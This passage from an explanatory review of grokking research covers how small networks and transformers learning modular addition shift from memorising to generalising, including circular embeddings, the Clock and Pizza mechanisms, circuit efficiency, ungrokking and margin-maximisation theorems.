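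Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, enlarged the table for the operation xʸ modulo 1997 by raising the number of allowed inputs from 97 to 1,997. As the table grew, memorisation disappeared from the diagrams and comprehension emerged, but no combination of settings in the diagrams produced grokking. The band that Liu and colleagues found therefore does not appear in every task.

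Three more diagrams for the ten-symbol task relate to causes that earlier researchers had proposed. Small batches, which make the gradients noisy, led to grokking, whereas large batches led to comprehension. Power and colleagues had found that noise helped their transformer, so the effect of noise seems to depend on the network. Embeddings that started close together did better than widely scattered ones. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference, which suggests that shrinking the embeddings does little to order them in this network.

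### A transformer for addition modulo 53

Liu and colleagues next tested their ideas on a transformer closer to the one in which grokking was discovered. It learned addition modulo 53, which has a table of 2,809 cells, using an embedding of 256 numbers for each symbol. When the team trained the embeddings and the decoder with the same settings, the network grokked. After 1,000 steps it got all the training cells right but only 10% of the held-out cells, and by step 20,000 it got all the cells in both sets right.

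The team plotted the embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. At step 1,000 the plot showed no order. When the network got every held-out cell right, the embeddings of the 53 numbers lay around a circle. Later work traced this arrangement to sines and cosines inside the network.

A measure of how many dimensions the embeddings effectively used gave a similar result across 100 runs. It rose until the networks generalised and then fell sharply, although it remained far above the two dimensions that a circle occupies. When the team kept only the first few principal components of the final embeddings, the network reached 99% accuracy, so it was relying on a small, ordered part of its embeddings.

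In these plots, the circle appeared as accuracy rose, but the order may have been building up for some time. When the team viewed the random starting embeddings along the directions that mattered at the end of training, part of the circle was already visible. *Two Speeds of Learning* reports that in networks learning modular addition and permutations, the features that feed the last layer also improved slowly from early in training, while the last layer adapted more quickly to the training cells. That study divides the network just before its last layer instead of just after the embeddings, but its results also fit a race between slow features and a fast readout.

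Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay on the transformer's decoder from about 0.01 to 30, while training the embeddings with no decay at a learning rate of 0.001. Moderate decay made the transformer generalise much sooner, a benefit they had not seen in the toy network. They suggest that embeddings of 256 numbers give the transformer so much spare capacity that it needs regularisation to favour a simpler decoder, but they did not test this explanation.

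This experiment separates the effect of decaying the embeddings from the effect of decaying the decoder, which ordinary training with AdamW combines. Decay can speed up generalisation without acting on the embeddings directly, so the embeddings do not have to shrink for the network to benefit. The result is still compatible with the view that small weights are what speeds up generalisation, because the decay was shrinking the decoder, which holds most of a transformer's weights.

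Dropout, the random zeroing of internal values, was also very effective. Power and colleagues had tried only a rate of 10%, while Liu and colleagues tried rates up to at least 40% in the decoder. Strong dropout cut the time to generalise to below 1,000 steps and removed the delay. Since dropout does not shrink weights directly, this supports the broader claim by Liu and colleagues that anything that limits the decoder's ability to memorise can help.

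### Where the theory stops

The toy network's results are hard to transfer to transformers, partly because it adds the two embeddings by design, while a transformer has to learn how to combine its inputs. Baek and colleagues found that building in a helpful operation reduces the amount of data a network needs. Their networks learned "equal modulo 3" from the fewest examples when the decoder received the squared difference between the two embeddings, which is zero when the two are equal.

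The main toy experiments also applied no decay to the embeddings, so they provide little evidence about training in which one value of λ applies to every weight, as in most grokking experiments. The exception is a single diagram in which decay on the embeddings had little effect.

A deeper problem is that the theory measures order by Euclidean distance, which does not suit modular addition. If the numbers lie in order around a circle, E₀ + E₂ and 2E₁ point in the same direction from the centre but have different lengths, so the pairs form no parallelogram. A decoder can still answer correctly by using only the direction. Liu and colleagues saw this in a toy network for modular addition, whose decoder had divided the plane into slices like a pizza. They suggest measuring distance as the decoder does, so that all points in one slice count as close, but the effective loss, the critical fraction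 and the formula for n all use Euclidean distance. Strictly, these results apply to ordinary addition and not to modular addition, the task most grokking research uses.

Evidence from transformers also shows that grokking depends on which cells of the table are in the training set, not just how many. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for addition modulo 97, but always put each cell and its mirror image, such as 5 + 8 and 8 + 5, on the same side of the split. With an ordinary random split of the same size, the network grokked. With the matched split, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as the team let more mirror images fall on opposite sides. The toy network could not show this effect, because it treats the two cells as one pair.

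Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) object more generally in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They accept that the toy network generalises once the data determine the right structure, but describe its architecture as inexpressive and doubt that the amount of data is the critical factor in more typical tasks. In particular, they argue that the amount of data cannot explain partial generalisation, in which held-out accuracy rises late and then stops well short of 100%.

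The parallelogram theory allows for intermediate accuracy, since a network may form some parallelograms and miss others. But it doesn't explain why a network would stay at that level when its data are sufficient. Varma and colleagues observed transformers that remained at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then reached 100% on the same training set. Since the data were sufficient throughout, the delay must come from how training changes the weights. They attribute it to competition between memorising and generalising solutions that need similar weight norms.

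## A transformer that adds modulo 113 and places numbers on circles

Liu and colleagues had seen the numbers form a circle in their transformer, but their theory of parallelograms could not explain how a network uses a circle to add. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a trained transformer and found that it adds numbers by adding angles. Knowing this, they could go back through the training run and see how much of the mechanism existed before held-out accuracy rose.

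Their main network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table's 12,769 cells. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, and they trained it with AdamW at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch. Held-out accuracy came close to 100% after about 10,000 steps.

### Adding angles

The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a runs through all 113 values. The embedding of a holds the coordinates of that point, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa).

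The attention heads and hidden units then find the coordinates of the combined angle, using two trigonometric identities:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The wrap-around takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles and brings it back to the same point. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

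cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other c.

The third identity only multiplies by fixed numbers, which an ordinary weight matrix can do. The first two multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other, and attention helps with this multiplication. An attention head assigns each input a weight and passes on the weighted embeddings. In two of the four heads, the weight was a wave in the inputs, so applying it to an embedding multiplied one wave by another. The other two heads mainly enlarged the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

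### Three plus four, modulo five

Modulo 5 with frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

For 3 + 4, the first two identities give

cosine: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sine: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

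These are the coordinates of 2, the right answer, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The scores for the candidates 0 to 4 are −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809.

The highest-scoring wrong answer here scores 0.309, well below the right answer's 1. Modulo 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998. The right answer would still score highest, but the margin is so small that the network would need enormous logits to reach a low loss. A second frequency helps because different wrong answers score close to 1 at that frequency. In the small example, frequency 2 places neighbours 144° apart, and adding its scores to those above gives 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for each of the others. Modulo 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel.

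### Evidence for five frequencies

A Fourier transform splits any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Each coordinate of the embeddings is a list of 113 values, one for each number, and can contain up to 56 frequencies. Random embeddings would contain all of them in similar amounts. The trained network's embeddings contained only six in appreciable amounts, and the later layers used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

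They then checked how well the formulas describe the rest of the network. The formulas explained 93–98% of the variance along each of the ten directions in the hidden layer that should carry cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)). A sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. That leaves little room for another mechanism, since the sum has only five adjustable numbers and the network produces more than 1.4 million logits over the whole table.

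A formula can fit a network without capturing what the network relies on, so the team also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the remainder was slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

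Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. The method also appears in other designs. Manir and Rupa found a few dominant frequencies in the embeddings of two simple networks and a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 97.

### Where the waves come from

Wang and colleagues explained why training arrives at waves by deriving them from the addition table. Raising one input by 1 shifts every answer by 1, and waves are the only patterns that such a shift leaves unchanged except in phase. In a simple two-layer network whose weights are still small, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others.

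Within one hidden unit, a frequency has three amplitudes, one in the weights for each input and one in the output weights. Each amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. In the simplest case, where the phases match and all three amplitudes equal r, their equations reduce to

dr/dt = Cr² − λr

where C is a positive constant. The wave dies out if r starts below λ/C and grows if it starts above. Weight decay thus sets a threshold for survival. In trained networks, Wang and colleagues saw the weights of most hidden units shrink towards zero while a few units grew, and the growing units had each settled largely on one frequency. These networks trained on 80% of the table, so the result bears more on which waves survive than on the long delays seen with less data.

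He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed how frequencies compete inside each hidden unit. They proved, for a simplified network, that the winning frequency is the one that happens to start with a large amplitude and well-matched phases. This would explain why the key frequencies change with the random starting point.

### Three measures of progress

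Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies of the finished network to define two quantities that they could compute at any point in training.

The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it relied on the circles alone.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five has little effect on them. A low excluded loss therefore means the network has memorised its training answers. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network has come to depend on the circles.

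A third measure, the Gini coefficient, comes from the study of income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly the strength of the embeddings is distributed over frequencies. For n strengths x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if one frequency has all the strength. If five of the 56 frequencies shared all the strength equally, it would be 0.91.

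### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The team used these measures to divide the main run into three phases. They call the set of weights that carries out the addition the "circuit".

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Held-out loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
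| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | – | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorisation, the network stores the training answers and does not yet use the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay limits how large the weights that store the answers can grow during this phase.

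During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from recalling memorized answers to computing them with the circles, while its accuracy barely changes. The team infer that weight decay drives this shift, because the sum of squared weights falls while the training loss hardly moves. The circles can produce the same training answers with smaller weights.

By the start of cleanup, the circuit works well enough to produce the training answers by itself. The loss then no longer maintains the memorised solution, so weight decay removes it. This pace is plausible because, at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay would shrink a weight that receives no gradient from the loss to 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of cleanup.

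Held-out accuracy jumps only in this last phase, after most of the circuit has formed. Until then, the memorised part adds enough noise to the logits of held-out cells to obscure the right answer. The team showed this by restricting the logits to the key frequencies, which removed the noise and made accuracy rise earlier than in the intact network.

The embeddings therefore contained useful circles before the jump but became cleanly circular only during it. The useful structure appears early enough to be a cause of generalisation, but the clean circle plotted from the finished network is partly a product of the same decay that lets the accuracy rise. The early structure is also easier to see in hindsight, because computing the two losses requires knowing the final network's key frequencies.

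The evidence that weight decay drives grokking is mostly about when the weights shrink, but a simulation in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) adds some support. The paper describes networks that minimise their weight norm while keeping the training loss at zero. It simulates an approximate version of this process on modular addition, with the training loss at exactly zero throughout. The network generalised after about 1,000 steps, and circles of equal size formed in its weights. Shrinking the weights therefore appears to be enough to produce the circles, at least in this simplified setting.

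### Changing or replacing weight decay

Nanda and colleagues also trained the network without weight decay. It did not grok, and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Power and colleagues' division run did grok without weight decay, but it used small batches and lasted a million steps, while Nanda and colleagues' standard run used exact gradients and lasted 40,000 steps.

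The team also compared λ = 0.3, 1 and 3. According to their text and loss graphs, stronger decay made the network grok sooner. But the paper's appendix gives average times in the opposite order, with about 3,000 steps for λ = 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 for λ = 1, and 20,000 for λ = 3. The appendix almost certainly swaps the first and last figures. If so, multiplying each time by its λ gives 6,000, 5,000–10,000 and 9,000, so the time was very roughly proportional to 1/λ over this tenfold range. At modulus 53, where the table is much smaller, the network never generalised with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5.

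In other runs, dropout on the hidden units replaced weight decay. The network grokked from all three random starting points at dropout rates of 20% and 50%, but not at 80%.

The dropout networks suggest that a network can generalise without clean circles in its embeddings. Their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.19–0.26, compared with 0.55–0.80 for the networks that generalised with weight decay. Yet the dropout networks got at least 99.6% of answers right, and cosines at their key frequencies explained 71–89% of the variance in their logits. They seem to add by much the same method as the weight-decay networks, but with more frequencies and far messier embeddings.

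The team's third regulariser, an L1 penalty, adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so pushes many weights to exactly zero. No network grokked with it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that using the circles requires spreading the computation over many hidden units, which dropout and weight decay encourage and L1 discourages. The experiment is weak evidence for this because they tried only strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and a much weaker penalty might have worked. The penalty also passed through Adam's running averages, whereas AdamW applies weight decay separately.

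### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also use circles to add without multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and described a second method, which averages the two embeddings. They named it the Pizza and called the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock.

In the modulo 5 example, the average of the points for 3 and 4 is (−0.250, −0.769), at 252°, and the average for 0 and 2 is (0.095, 0.294), at 72°. Both sums equal 2 modulo 5, and the two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each answer has its own line, so the decoder only has to find the nearest one, which gives slices like those in Liu and colleagues' toy network. The decoder can treat opposite sides of the centre alike by taking absolute values, which standard hidden units can compute easily.

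The method has a weak spot. If the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The score for candidate c therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. They took a transformer whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight and kept one circle of its embeddings at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for 33% of the cells, and three circles for 91%. A transformer with ordinary attention got every cell right with three circles. As the team moved gradually from equal-weight to ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock.

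Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two methods. They examined Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one of each kind, and grouped the hidden units by frequency. In both networks, the signals entering each group formed the same shape, a flat disc, which is produced by adding two points on a circle. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side differed. Their signals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate.

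*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues for a common method. In one of the Pizza networks, a hidden unit of frequency 15 that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is close to 4. Such a unit narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of numbers, and units of other frequencies narrow it further. These sets resemble the cosets that Stander and colleagues found in networks trained on permutations.

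The Clock and Pizza dispute concerns the decoder, since both methods start from numbers on circles. A more serious challenge to the circle is that many of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied had no circles that met their standard. Among transformers that reached 100% held-out accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the other networks placed the numbers along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve. The low shares are partly due to a strict test, which required the four main directions of the embeddings to match pure waves almost perfectly, so a network with slightly noisy circles would fail. Noise doesn't explain the lines, however, and Zhong and colleagues left open how the networks with lines add.

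These networks also trained on 80% of the table. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments modulo 113, networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalised immediately, so circles may be more common in networks that generalise late.

### When the circles appear

Later studies have measured the timing in other networks, and their results depend on what they measured. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) compared every pair of embeddings in a simple network learning addition modulo 53. If the numbers lie on circles, the similarity of two embeddings depends only on the difference between the numbers, so a grid of similarities shows diagonal bands. Faint bands appeared at epoch 300, when training accuracy peaked, and were clearer at epoch 450, as held-out accuracy began to rise. Salah and Yevick judged the bands by eye from a few snapshots.

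In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for loops in the embeddings using persistent homology, a technique that detects holes in a cloud of points and measures how prominent they are. In transformers learning addition modulo 197, this measure for the most prominent loop stayed at its starting level of about 0.08 throughout memorisation, then rose to 0.20–0.25 together with held-out accuracy, not ahead of it. Results for moduli 113 and 149 were similar.

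The two findings are compatible if noise hides the circle at first. A loop has a visible hole only when the points lie close to it, and Tang and colleagues note that the loop became apparent once the network's internal features had fallen from 20 or more effective dimensions to about five. In that case, their measure would detect the end of cleanup better than the start of circuit formation. They also saved the network only every 500 steps and averaged over five runs that generalised at different times, which would hide a short lead.

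Measures based on frequencies do change earlier. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), the network's internal features aligned more closely with the waves needed for the task as they concentrated into fewer directions, and both changes began before the network grokked. The correlation between alignment and spread averaged −0.82. Concentration alone was not enough for grokking, since a simpler network also concentrated its features but did not grok. Its features showed almost no alignment with the waves.

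*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) reports the largest set of runs, with 95 transformers trained on addition modulo 97, many with an extra training objective. All 51 that generalised had first passed at least one of two thresholds: the eight strongest frequencies held more than 45% of the embeddings' strength, or held-out cells with the same answer had begun to have similar representations inside the network. No network concentrated more than 80% of the strength in eight frequencies without generalising. The first result does not show that embeddings must change before a network generalises, because a run could pass the second threshold through its later features alone.

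These measurements show only the order of events. Salah and Yevick also froze the embeddings at their random starting values. No bands formed and the network did not grok, so in that network generalisation depended on training the embeddings. But freezing them also leaves the network with fewer adjustable weights, and the experiment does not show whether generalisation required circles in particular.

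## Random labels and shrunken datasets: which solution needs smaller weights

Nanda and colleagues inferred that circles need smaller weights than stored answers, but did not measure how much weight each solution needs. Varma and colleagues measured this and based their explanation of grokking on the difference.

### Three premises

The explanation assumes that a network can fit the training data with either a memorising solution or a generalising one. It also assumes that the network learns the generalising solution more slowly, and that this solution has higher circuit efficiency, meaning it produces logits of a given size with a smaller weight norm.

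After a network has fitted its data, larger logits still reduce the training loss, while weight decay penalises large weights. The network can therefore lower its total loss by strengthening the efficient solution and weakening the other, without changing its training answers. Generalisation is delayed because the network learns the generalising solution slowly and has to rely on memorising until that solution is available.

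Varma and colleagues tested whether these premises are enough to produce grokking by simulating a network of two fixed lookup tables. Both tables gave the right answers on the training data, but only the generalising table did so on held-out data, where the other gave confident wrong answers. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table. With all three premises built in, the held-out loss fell long after the training loss. It never fell when the generalising table needed larger weights than the other, and it fell immediately when both tables learned at the same speed.

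### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the cost formula comes from the simulation. Let g and m be the amounts that the generalising and memorising solutions add to the correct logit on every training cell. Doubling every weight in a network with several layers more than doubles its logits, so the formula uses a power κ:

squared weight norm = P_g² · g^(2/κ) + P_m² · m^(2/κ)

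P_g and P_m are the weight norms that the generalising and memorising solutions need to produce a logit of 1. Suppose P_g = 1, P_m = 2 and κ = 1.2, and the network needs a total logit of 9. On held-out cells, the memorising solution adds its logit, m, to a wrong answer rather than the correct one.

| g | m | Squared weight norm | On held-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | wrong answer leads by 9 |
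| 1 | 8 | 129.0 | wrong answer leads by 7 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | tie |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | right answer leads by 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | right answer leads by 9 |

Every row has the same training loss, so weight decay alone determines which one training favours. A network that has just memorised its data is in the first row, and each step towards g = 8 reduces its squared norm. Held-out accuracy stays at zero until the tie, by which time the squared norm has fallen by 61%.

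The mixture with the lowest weight-decay penalty keeps a little memorisation because the first unit of logit from either solution adds less to the penalty than later units do. Varma and colleagues proved that, for κ below 2, the best shares are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). Here the exponent is −3, which gives a split of 8 to 1. For κ of 2 or more, the most efficient solution produces the whole logit. Neither result depends on the strength of weight decay, so stronger decay would reduce the total logit below 9 but leave the split at 8 to 1.

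In one real training run, the network had fitted its training data by step 200, when its weight norm peaked. The generalising part of the correct logit overtook the memorising part by step 1,500, the held-out loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The example predicts this order, although the team warn that their measure tends to overstate the generalising part.

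### What memorising costs

A memorising solution has to store every cell added to the training set, so it should need larger weights as the set grows. A generalising solution already gives the right answer for new cells, so its weights should not need to grow.

To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the solutions. To get networks that only memorised, they trained one-layer transformers on cells of the modulo 113 table with random answers, which leave no rule to find. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large parts of the real addition table and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves that the circles produce. They varied the amount of data, the random starting point and λ, then compared networks that gave the correct answer similar logits.

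As predicted, the weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of cells in the random-label networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. But the norm varied widely between starting points, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones. The random-label results may also overestimate the norm needed to memorise real addition, where a network can store 5 + 8 and 8 + 5 as one fact.

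If memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows and generalising does not, there should be a critical dataset size at which both solutions need equally large weights. Weight decay favours generalising on datasets larger than this and memorising on smaller ones.

Separate evidence supports the premise about speed. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long transformers of different sizes took to memorise random answers and to generalise on modular division after training on half the table. Small networks memorised so slowly that they generalised first, with no delay. Larger networks memorised much faster. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of the network's estimated capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Delays began to appear consistently at roughly the network size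 where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset.

### Taking data away

A network should stop generalising if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 cells of the addition table, then continued training them on random subsets of between 390 and 1,494 cells. On the small subsets, accuracy on the remaining cells fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The team call this "ungrokking".

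The networks had trained on all those remaining cells earlier, so they were forgetting answers they had learned. Neural networks often forget old material when they learn something new, but here the team had only removed examples. Accuracy after retraining changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The team found similar forgetting on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the threshold subset size did not depend on λ.

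Ordered embeddings and relatively small weights have both been proposed as causes of generalisation. The networks had both when retraining began, because they started from the generalising solution, but most of them still lost that solution on small subsets, so neither property was enough to keep a network generalising once the data favoured memorising.

### Partial generalisation

Near the critical dataset size, the two solutions need about equally large weights, so a network might learn a mixture of the two and generalise only partly. The theory allows this but does not require it, since for large κ the network should use only one solution. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starting points, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 cells. At least six ended with partial accuracy that had risen late in training, and one of these reached 83%.

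Those six may not have finished, since many other runs reached 100% after a long pause. One network, trained on 1,532 cells, stayed at about 55% for ten million steps, then reached 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The team suspect it had found a more efficient generalising solution, and they guess many of the partial runs would also have reached 100% with more training.

The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already generalised settled at about 70% accuracy on 800–1,000 cells, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 cells to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

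Shorter experiments give a higher threshold for the amount of data needed to generalise. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw no grokking with 25% of the table or less in runs of up to 30,000 steps, and concluded that generalisation was impossible below that level. Yet the network trained on 1,532 cells, 12% of its table, generalised after about 18 million steps. A threshold measured in a short run therefore depends both on which solution needs smaller weights and on how slowly networks learn from little data.

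### Decay sets the pace

If relative efficiency determines which solution a network ends up with, the strength of weight decay should affect how soon the network generalises but not whether it eventually does. Truong and colleagues make the same distinction, crediting Varma and colleagues with explaining which solution the network ends up with and proposing their own law for how long it takes to switch.

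Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derived a similar separation for very weak decay. They proved, under mild conditions, that the weights first follow nearly the same path as they would without decay, until they reach a set of solutions where the loss is flat. After a time of order 1/λ, the weights drift along that set towards smaller norms. In this limit, λ determines how fast they drift but not which path they take.

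There are exceptions in practice, such as decay so strong that a network cannot fit its data. Nanda and colleagues' modulo 53 network, which needed λ = 5 to generalise, may be another. On the efficiency account, the failed run with λ = 1 either needed more time or had become stuck in a worse solution. The second explanation is plausible because, when Varma and colleagues trained networks on small subsets, those that started from the generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights.

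The account also changes how to interpret the fall in weight norm. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), all 14 tracked runs with a delay had a smaller norm when they generalised than when they had fitted the data, with a median ratio of 0.42. Networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. Small weights may be what allows a network to generalise, but Varma and colleagues argue the reverse, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). In their view, the network first finds an efficient solution, and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy.

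### Why the cheapest solution uses waves

The experiments show that the generalising solution needs only small weights when there is enough data, but they don't explain why it consists of circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained the circles for a simple network by working out mathematically which solution uses its weights most efficiently.

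The margin of a cell is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and a network's margin is the smallest over its training cells. Maximizing the margin for a fixed norm is equivalent to minimizing the norm for a fixed margin, so the maximum-margin solution is the most efficient one under whichever norm is used. Morwani and colleagues connect this to training with a theorem from earlier work. As the penalty on the norm approaches zero, the solution that minimizes the penalized loss, once its weights are rescaled to norm 1, has a margin that approaches the maximum.

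Their network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. The logit for answer c is

f_c(a, b) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights from the two inputs to hidden unit i, and wᵢ are its output weights. The values of uᵢ(a) across all hidden units act as the embedding of a.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The modulus p is a prime greater than 2, and the training set is the whole table.
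- The network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and no biases.
- The norm is the cube root of the sum of ‖unit i‖³, where ‖unit i‖ is the ordinary norm of all the weights belonging to unit i.

Every network with the maximum margin then has a single frequency k in each active hidden unit:

u(a) = r cos(2πka/p + α)

v(b) = r cos(2πkb/p + β)

w(c) = r cos(2πkc/p + α + β)

The constants r, α and β can differ between units. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit. The maximum margin at norm 1 is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

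A unit concentrates on one frequency because its average margin depends on a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of three amplitudes, one each for u, v and w. The norm limits the total of the squared amplitudes. Splitting that total equally between two frequencies divides each amplitude by √2 and each product by about 2.8, so the two products add up to only 71% of the product for a single frequency.

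Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets every cell right by storing each answer separately, with two hidden units per cell, instead of using a few dominant frequencies. Comparing this lookup network with the best wave solution gives a rough estimate of the critical dataset size. With optimally scaled weights, a lookup network that stores n cells has a margin of about 0.385/n at norm 1. This equals the margin of the best wave solution when n = √(2p) · (p − 1), or about 1,680 cells at p = 113. With more data than that, the wave solution needs smaller weights to reach the same margin.

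This is surprisingly close to the 1,500–2,050 cells at which Varma and colleagues looked for partial generalisation. The agreement is probably partly luck, since they used a transformer and the ordinary weight norm, and there may be ways to memorise that need smaller weights than two units per cell.

In experiments modulo 71, networks of this type trained with the matching penalty approached the predicted margin, and nearly every unit had a single frequency. Networks with standard hidden units and an ordinary L2 penalty came close, with about 90% of a typical unit's strength in one frequency. The theorem describes transformers less accurately. It predicts that all 56 frequencies will appear modulo 113, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five.

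### Learning from part of the table

A theorem about the whole table cannot show that small weights lead to generalisation, because no cells are held out. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same kind of network trained on part of the table.

They begin with lazy training, in which the network's internal features hardly change, so it behaves like a kernel method, which combines fixed features. Because the symbols are arbitrary, such a method must perform equally well on every relabelling of the table, and no fixed set of features suits them all. The team prove that, for some constant C, a network trained this way on fewer than Cp² of the p² cells has an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The result covers only squared error, and the team leave open whether accuracy must also be low.

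This suggests why the generalising solution takes longer to learn, which Varma and colleagues left unexplained. A network can fit its training data in the lazy regime, but it has to change its features to generalise from a small share of the table. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, a measure of the features barely changed until the network had fitted the data, then changed greatly.

Their positive result measures the size of a network by its largest single weight. They chose this measure because AdamW, when trained on the whole dataset at each step, can only settle at solutions of a problem in which no weight exceeds 1/λ. Suppose that the number of hidden units is at least 8p and grows no faster than in proportion to p. If a network fits its training data with a margin of order p after its largest weight is scaled to 1, then with high probability its error rate on the whole table is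 at most of order

√(p^(5/3) / n)

where n is the number of training cells, ignoring logarithmic factors. The share of the table needed therefore shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3) as p grows. At p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640 cells, or 21% of the table, but the formula leaves out constants and so does not predict an actual threshold.

Morwani and colleagues proved that when the network is trained on the whole table, the most efficient solution consists of waves. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that any sufficiently efficient solution generalises from part of the table. They used waves to show that such a solution exists, but did not prove that every such solution uses them.

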